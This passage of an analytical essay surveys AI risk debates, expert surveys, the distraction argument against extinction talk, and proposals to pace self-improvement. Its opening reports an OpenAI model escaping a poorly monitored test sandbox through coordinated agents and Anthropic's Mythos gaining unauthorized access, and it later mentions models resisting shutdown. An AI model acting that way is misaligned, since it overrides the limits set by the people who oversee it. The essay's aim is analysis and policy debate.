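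Two specialists Booth interviewed emphasized different problems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if a company cannot contain this one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit safety systems in nuclear plants, blamed ordinary carelessness. "Sandboxes are actually notoriously insecure," she said of test environments like OpenAI's. OpenAI's was never fully sealed off, whereas nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

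The investigation supports both Khlaaf's and Hobbhahn's views. OpenAI's missed warnings are the sort of failure Khlaaf describes, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation. The coordination of hundreds of agents across separate environments is closer to what worries Hobbhahn. Khlaaf's diagnosis implies that escapes should become rare if companies adopt the precautions of a nuclear plant, whereas Hobbhahn worries that more capable models may keep finding ways out even then.

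The same employee said that related incidents had been happening inside OpenAI for a while. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that its Mythos model gained unauthorized access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed them. Outsiders know about such cases mainly because companies choose to disclose them. Booth reports that California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose its incident because the threatened harm was too small. If companies keep smaller incidents to themselves, loss of control will look more hypothetical than it is.

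### Catastrophe without a decisive moment

The usual picture of long-term risk also includes a single decisive event, such as an AI system seizing power. Several writers think this picture is wrong but disagree about what should replace it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that today's AI could be an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not end civilization but could push countries towards using weapons that would. Even without AGI, AI could play a similar role if governments that fear losing a technological race neglect safety and stop cooperating on other dangers.

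*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, separates decisive risks from accumulative ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes her accumulative scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society. None of these would destroy it alone, but together they could leave it so fragile that a further shock sets off an irreversible collapse. Most of these problems are what people usually call near-term harms, so her argument combines near-term causes with long-term severity.

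Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only ever make things worse. In reality, damage often provokes a response, such as a new law, a boycott or a better product. A simple model shows why this matters. Let H be the damage a society is carrying, h the new damage each year and r the share it repairs each year:

H(next year) = (1 − r)·H + h

If a society suffers a constant amount of harm, h, each year and repairs a fraction, r, of its accumulated damage, the damage levels off at h/r. Suppose the society starts with no damage, suffers 10 units of harm a year and collapses when damage reaches 100. If it repairs 20% of its damage each year, the total never exceeds 50, however long the harm continues. If it repairs only 5%, the total would level off at 200, so the society collapses in the fourteenth year, when damage passes 100.

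Kasirzadeh's conclusion does not follow if harms only add up. Her conclusion also requires AI to weaken society's ability to repair itself. Her scenario includes this, since people who no longer trust the news or the courts will struggle to agree on a remedy. But this is an empirical claim, and nobody has measured anything like that ability for a whole society.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on how much institutions depend on people. As Saeri and colleagues summarize the argument, power is spread out today partly because economies, states and cultures need people's labour, thought and consent. If AI made all three unnecessary, people would lose the influence they get from strikes, purchases and votes. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens could earn a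 living. Institutions might slowly stop serving people even if no AI system rebelled.

But people would probably notice that they were losing influence and fight back. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider conflict and assume that AI-assisted security forces would suppress a revolution. He cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI so differently that a "global and permanent" loss of influence is unlikely.

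This objection is serious, but it is much stronger for the early stages than for the later ones. The writers could strike because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work AI already does costs the employer nothing. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Regional differences may not last either, if countries that keep people in charge lose trade or military power to those that don't. So the outcome depends on whether people act while they still have something to withhold.

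Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow, they argue, because organizations have to reorganize their work and because people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. They expect people to remain in control, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than prepare for one moment of superintelligence.

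Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that slow adoption limits risk is persuasive for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies. A company that builds a better model can use it in its own research the same day, without having to persuade customers or rebuild a factory. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The Hugging Face attack also began inside a laboratory, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the damage was limited and that better security might have prevented it, but this assumes security can keep improving as fast as the models do.

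Makrehchi tries to allow for both possibilities by expecting AI's typical effects to be manageable but with "singularity-class tail risks". Almost any outcome fits this description, because a quiet decade would count as typical and a disaster as the tail. The distinction is more useful as advice, since governments could handle most uses of AI with ordinary audits and liability, and reserve staged releases, independent checks and emergency shutdowns for the extreme ones.

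Jedlička proposes that the disruption might come before the technology. He defines a social singularity as a break in social life that people cause by expecting a technological singularity. He compares this with a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and thereby make it fail. Expectations about AI could also have the opposite effect. If enough people believed that superintelligence was imminent and organized to stop it, they might prevent it. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

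Jedlička is right that expectations can change events before AI reaches any technical threshold. But his definition is too loose to say when a social singularity has begun. It requires a response to AI that is "sufficiently powerful and institutionally consequential" to redirect development, whether by speeding AI up, slowing it down or stopping it. Anthropic has committed vast sums to computing because it expects AI to become far more valuable. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slower pace because they feared where AI was heading. If both count, almost any large reaction confirms the theory. Jedlička acknowledges that his model is not fully predictive and that the timing is hard to foresee. To test the idea, someone would have to name in advance a decision that would change because of expectations alone, such as a ban on training certain models before any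 of them had done serious damage.

### What experts rank highest

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would take extra precautions, and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. These were the five risks with the highest average severity:

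| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without extra precautions | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

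All the estimates cover the same five years, so the differences between them cannot be due to timing. The list includes both dangers that people would normally call near-term and dangers they would call long-term. False information is already widespread, power may become concentrated gradually, and "dangerous capabilities" covers both criminals who misuse AI and AI systems that escape control. AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the risk closest to the classic singularity story, was not in the top five. But the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without extra precautions, a higher chance than they gave false information.

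The order within the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. Different people also rated different risks, because the experts assessed only subjects they knew, with 120 experts on dangerous capabilities and 71 on false information. When all of them could choose up to three top concerns from the whole list, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power with 24%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

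The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts about the combined chance and warn that catastrophes are probably correlated. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

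"Catastrophe" is also broader than it sounds. It includes events that cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global breakdown of trust, so an expert could expect false information to cause a catastrophe without expecting it to kill anyone. Treating the first two thresholds as equal implies a value of $100,000 per death, while US government agencies typically use more than $10 million.

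There are good reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and they rated the dangers they specialize in. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger disasters of around 800 million deaths. The study is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how likely catastrophes are.

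The experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. Their typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, but they gave sharply different probabilities of catastrophe, especially for risks such as superintelligence, which, unlike cybercrime, have no past cases to count. This difference in evidence, shown in the first table, may explain more of the disagreement between the "near-term" and "long-term" camps than the timing of the risks does.

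### Why experts disagree

Estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, range from 99% for Yampolskiy to below 1% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level, looking for the beliefs behind such differences.

Respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that its operators could always turn it off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group also wanted AGI sooner than the second did. Both views concern how harm would come about and do not specify when.

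Many respondents did not know the concepts that safety researchers use. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess both do better if they stay switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the others.

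Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

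Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents answered questions, read one of four randomly assigned texts, and then answered the same questions again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. Respondents' opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have had more effect, though people learn little about a field from a few minutes of reading.

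The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and safety researchers made up 9% of the respondents, or about ten people at most. Most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Some answers may also be out of date. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that surpasses the best human scientists at research, but they answered before AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

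The two camps overlap more than the clusters suggest. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable for somebody who thinks a 1% chance of disaster deserves serious research but hears colleagues put the chance at 50%.

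Some respondents took catastrophe seriously but expected a different cause. When Field asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that it comes from rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as fake news and rising inequality. Another said people wrongly think they can turn off a misbehaving AI. The first respondent might spend a safety budget on labour policy and reliable news, and the second on containment, even if both gave the same P(doom).

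## Does the framing draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of talk about superintelligence and extinction think that the more people hear about a future catastrophe, the less attention, money and legislation go to the harm AI already does, such as when biased hiring tools reject applicants. Researchers have tested this distraction argument fairly well on individuals but hardly at all on institutions.

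### The critics' case

The worry that this framing draws attention away from present harms predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a set of interviews from 2022, one expert praised the "wonderful stories" about superintelligence in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. The expert said such stories are easy to talk about, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

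This question became a public dispute in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalized groups, criticized the letter, and that June she described talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. The journal Nature wrote in an editorial the same month that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, objected that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

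An essay in Undark suggests why companies might encourage this shift in attention, arguing that warning about a hypothetical danger demands "far less sacrifice on their part" than dealing with present harms. A company that warns about a superintelligence in 2040 can keep selling its products unchanged, while one that admits its hiring tool is biased may have to withdraw it and compensate people.

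A committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, accepted a milder form of the argument. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee did not rule out a catastrophe, but it thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and the sexual exploitation of children. The article is more concerned with who sets the priorities. It accuses wealthy countries of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones, and points out that Kenya had damaging misinformation campaigns before large language models existed.

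### The argument as premises

Most of these statements are a sentence or two long and don't explain how the distraction happens. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the reasoning from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies steer public debate towards future risks, and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
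2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harm that AI causes today.

The argument's conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject at least one of its two premises, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt both.

Investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT could explain both trends, since its success attracted investors and also alarmed people. That explanation is reasonable for fear of extinction, but hopeful predictions can themselves be a reason to invest. Masayoshi Son explained his $100 billion fund by predicting that the singularity was coming.

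Executives in other industries have long dominated policy discussions. Those at tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down the dangers of their products, which suggests that AI executives' influence comes from money and would exist without any talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also found little evidence that AI companies were steering the debate towards the future. They cite Google's decision to take its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 because its pictures were biased and historically wrong. Company leaders have talked far more about future dangers since then, and several called for slower AI development in September 2026. But if they were trying to avoid regulation, this was a risky approach, because frightened voters tend to want more rules.

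The reconstruction makes the argument easier to reject than it needs to be. Premise 1 requires all four effects to occur, but a critic like Buolamwini needs only one that is large enough. Her best candidate is the effect on legislation, because laws determine what officials spend their time on.

Swoboda and colleagues reject premise 2 because attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. A rule that makes companies report incidents, for example, could reveal both a biased system and one that escapes control. They concede that there are some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data might do nothing to stop a model from resisting shutdown, so people worried about bias and people worried about loss of control could want to spend the same money differently.

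Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. He has a stake in the paper's conclusion, but anyone can check its reasoning without trusting him.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 to test whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced each sample by gender and political ideology.

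Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text. The first group read about AI as a threat to human existence, the second about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

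Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its benefits, and its immediate risks, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third study.

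The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The last column gives the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
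|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
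| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. Six of the seven figures for immediate risks are also positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines distracted people from those risks. In the third study, people in every group still considered AI more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in how serious participants in the second study thought immediate harms would be. This fall narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the largest change in the table, although some of the others are on a shorter scale. The third study used the same question with more people and found a small rise. Weighted equally, the two studies give an average fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance.

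The third study was large enough to detect a sizeable effect, so its non-significant results are evidence against one. A calculation from its uncorrected p-values indicates that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely on any of its three ten-point scales for immediate risks. So if the headlines distracted people, the effect was probably small.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that talking about long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones. She doesn't seem to have hoped for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding but criticizes her for announcing it with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom".

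It is about right to say that the framing does not automatically draw attention away from present harms. Participants gave their ratings after reading five headlines, whereas critics worry about the effect of years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, but time and money spent on one danger are not available for the others.

### Budgets, staff and agendas

The most damaging form of distraction could happen without anyone changing their mind about bias or fraud. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that the Zurich experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but point out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise, public agendas and the attention of regulators. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about a faulty benefits system, which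 readers then never see. The experiments could not detect this effect because Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines that participants read.

Whether present harms lose out depends on how much the total budget grows. Suppose a regulator spends a share s of its budget on catastrophic risk and the rest on present harms. Public alarm then raises that share to s′ and multiplies the whole budget by k. Present harms get less money than before only if:

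k < (1 − s)/(1 − s′)

If the share of a fixed budget spent on catastrophic risk rises from 10% to 40%, work on present harms loses a third of its money. The budget would have to grow by half to prevent that loss. Adding staff can be harder than adding money, and someone who is good at testing whether a model can copy itself may know little about discrimination in lending.

There is little evidence about real institutions. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs even though the risk of extinction had been in the news all year. They add that, judging by Google searches, public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew, and that organizations working on it kept receiving grants. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

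These facts make a collapse of interest in present harms implausible, but they don't rule out a smaller decline. An executive order can mention bias without funding any work to detect it, and the philanthropies might have given even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that same month is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers, just as climate summits focus on warming instead of local air pollution. That may well justify the choice, but with only four roundtables on risks, each one on loss of control left one fewer for other subjects.

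Swoboda and colleagues noted that California's Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because the bill overlooked smaller AI models that might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. So politicians now legislate for future AI, as premise 1 says, but in California they dealt with a present harm first.

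In Washington, work on present harms lost ground because the Trump administration treated regulation as an obstacle in a race with other countries, so fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the change. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his own order declared that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence". The House draft of June 2026 looks more like the trade the critics fear, since it paired audits of frontier developers with a suspension of state laws. But the suspension would probably have weakened California's protection against catastrophes too.

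None of this shows how large the effect on institutions is. Measuring it would require comparing the staff hours, investigations and grants devoted to each kind of harm before and after interest in extinction risk surged, and estimating what would have happened without that surge.

### Decisions that people put off

Blockchain.News' *AGI Without Singularity* (2026) summarizes a post on X from 24 February 2026 by Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Mollick argued that stories of AI as either catastrophe or salvation hide a third possibility, that AGI arrives without a singularity, and that people who overlook this possibility put off decisions they need to make now.

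Mollick's argument applies to optimists as much as pessimists. Redesigning a school's exams is pointless if AI is about to kill everyone or make everyone rich, and matters only if life goes on in a recognizable form. Suppose a retraining programme costs 1 unit and its benefits, worth 4 units, arrive only in this middle case. The programme is worthwhile if the middle case is more than 25% likely. An official who gives the middle case 10%, having heard only the two dramatic stories, will wait, while one who gives it 60% will go ahead.

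He made the same point on a podcast that month, which Global Advisors (2026) quotes. He said nobody knows whether AI will become extremely powerful and autonomous, but "we do know it's disruptive today". According to Global Advisors, he thinks that even if companies stopped developing AI now, its effects on jobs, privacy and security would take a decade to work through. Wharton's *We're Focusing on the Wrong Kind of AI Apocalypse* describes an earlier article for Time in which he made a similar case, warning about deepfakes and misinformation and urging organizations to make deliberate choices about how AI would affect work and learning.

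By November 2026 Mollick was also using the distraction argument. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying that people should "obviously" worry about the apocalypse, but he had "1,000 other things" to worry about that were already going to happen. His main example was jobs. He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and fears that panic about extinction will make it impossible to talk about anything else.

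Dramatic stories may plausibly cause delay, but Mollick's own evidence suggests another explanation. He told Mills that he talks to chief executives all the time and that "they don't know what to do with this technology". Managers who don't know what AI is good for will hesitate whatever they have heard about the singularity. Some delay is sensible. A school that signs a five-year contract for an AI tutor may regret it within months if much better tutors appear, whereas a rule about which student data a tutor may collect will probably remain useful. Mollick's advice is strongest for decisions like this rule, which make sense in many possible futures and would cause harm if postponed.

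Mollick's complaint also leaves open what people should do instead. Six days before his post, the Cato Institute's *The AI Future* similarly warned that society might fail because it "chose spectacle over stewardship". Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries about governments that rush to "do something" and restrict people's freedom without good reason, while Mollick wants a policy on jobs. Both consider the dramatic stories a bad guide, but they might well oppose each other's proposals.

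### Remedies that come with each story

Discourse researchers study what each way of talking about AI leads people to propose. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three camps by analysing one text from each. It represents people worried about existential risk with *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); those who want AI to advance as fast as possible with the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and critics of present harms with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

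| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | A misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | AI deepens existing inequality |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs and markets | Affected communities |
| Remedy | An international "off switch" for developing superintelligence | Fewer rules and faster building | Community control of research, and the right to refuse to build a system |

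The remedies are hard to combine. An off switch needs a strong central authority, which Andreessen opposes outright and which would give DAIR's communities little say. If a government accepts MIRI's description of the problem, paying research participants fairly will seem irrelevant. This distraction is subtler than the kind the Zurich experiments tested, because people could remain concerned about bias but stop seeing it as the problem AI policy is meant to solve.

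Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three camps treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. This is true of MIRI's text but a strained reading of DAIR's. Almost anyone who calls for action warns that things will go badly without it, as a doctor does when telling a patient to stop smoking. Such a warning does not imply that the future is nearly fixed.

Oldenburg and Papyshev deliberately chose manifestos, which state a position in its purest form, but one manifesto can't represent everyone who shares a worry. European rules on loss of control require tests and incident reports but not an off switch, so fear of a powerful AI system doesn't have to lead to MIRI's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe the EU's AI Act as focused on present harms rather than speculative ones, although it covers both. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach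 policymakers through lobbying, the media or something else. Their study therefore shows which remedies each camp prefers, but not whether any camp's story changed a law.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and posts on Twitter (now X) from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main disputes, over whether people design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from sheer scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use AI, especially whether to develop it faster or more slowly. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar frame, which fits Mollick's complaint about the missing middle.

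The dispute over how fast AI will advance may itself draw attention away from present harms. A biased hiring tool needs an audit whether the next model arrives in three months or three years, so someone who wants that audit has no obvious side to take in the dispute. But Anthis and colleagues aimed to build a theory, not to test whether one topic displaced another. They interviewed AI professionals rather than the officials who set budgets, and the texts they studied predate the arguments of 2025 and 2026.

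*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a study of the World Health Organization, separates "strong" narratives, such as the singularity and superintelligence, from "weak" ones about particular applications. It finds that academic writing and public debate mostly engage with the strong kind. But the strong category also includes the idea that AI is a transformative force whose harms demand urgent action, so a campaigner against bias can use a strong narrative too. The distinction is therefore partly about how specific a claim is, whatever danger it concerns. A hospital deciding whether to use AI to read scans needs to know how often the system misses tumours in patients like its own, which it can't learn from a general warning about either bias or superintelligence.

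## Proposals to limit how fast and how far AI advances

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, employees and company leaders proposed limits that might tell an AI company's engineers when to stop, which a general warning about superintelligence does not do. Some proposals would ban anyone from building superintelligence. Others would slow down self-improvement or cap how far AI may surpass people. A company could comply with one of these limits and still break another. If it took fifty years to reach superintelligence, it would break a ban while respecting almost any speed limit. A company whose models went from mediocre to nearly human in a month would break a speed limit without reaching a cap.

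### Forbidding superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, goes further and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

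Unlike the pause, which would have ended on a fixed date, this ban would end only when enough scientists and voters were satisfied. Experts disagree so sharply about the risk of catastrophe that satisfying them might take decades. Supporters would probably reply that the delay is intentional, since it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build the banned systems.

It would be hard to define what a ban on superintelligence covers. Companies build more capable models by improving earlier ones, and engineers can't be sure before a training run how capable the result will be. In practice, officials would have to cap capability at some level below superintelligence, and they would need a way to measure it.

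Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Their evidence includes the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A lawsuit doesn't require Congress to act, and a judge could order the named companies to stop. But California's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. An order would also leave competitors outside the case free to continue. And if companies learn that candid warnings can be used as evidence against them, their leaders may give fewer.

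### Slowing self-improvement

Anthropic made a more cautious request in June 2026, when Favaro and Clark wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, 2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this as a call for a global agreement to pause or slow down, but the quoted sentence supports only having the option to do so.

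Anthropic offered few details about how a slowdown would work. According to Scientific American, the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading companies would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had dismissed Anthropic's code figures, didn't think the call was genuine. He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

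The next month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The word "pace" confused some readers. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes an interpretation by Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the study of software explosions. Eth compared pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour, at least until somebody can turn the engine off. Another commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes had "no idea" how to measure such a speed limit.

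Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

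On 30 November he turned this into an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh summarizes its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
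- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The second part would cover models that never leave the laboratory, which the Senate draft might not. The fourth part is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei recommends a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he thinks AI can't yet build its successors without human help but may be able to soon, and that waiting periods could stop the process "from accelerating out of control".

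Anthropic will wait only 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though staff may use it for safety and security work during that time. It also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the meantime, the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh adds that over 100 more technical staff are moving to safety and security work, and that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments, so the company could drop them.

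### What a waiting period would change

A two-week wait is short compared with a training run of several months, but it can matter more when generations arrive faster. In the earlier example of a software explosion, the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations take just under 24 months, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. A two-week wait after each of the first nine would add 18 weeks to the total.

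| Wait before a new model may work on its successor | Time for ten generations | Shortest possible gap between generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | No minimum |
| 14 days | 28 months | 14 days |
| 60 days | 42 months | 60 days |
| 90 days | 51 months | 90 days |

A waiting period therefore slows progress only a little while progress is already slow, but a great deal once it becomes explosive. Any fixed wait prevents generations from accumulating without limit before a particular date, which is what made the original process run away. A 14-day wait would still allow as many as 26 generations a year, however, and two weeks isn't long to understand a model that may be unlike its predecessor. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six a year.

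The table is too favourable to waiting periods in one respect, because it assumes that all work stops during the wait. Amodei's plan restricts only the new model, so researchers and older models could keep working and might finish much of the next generation before the wait ends.

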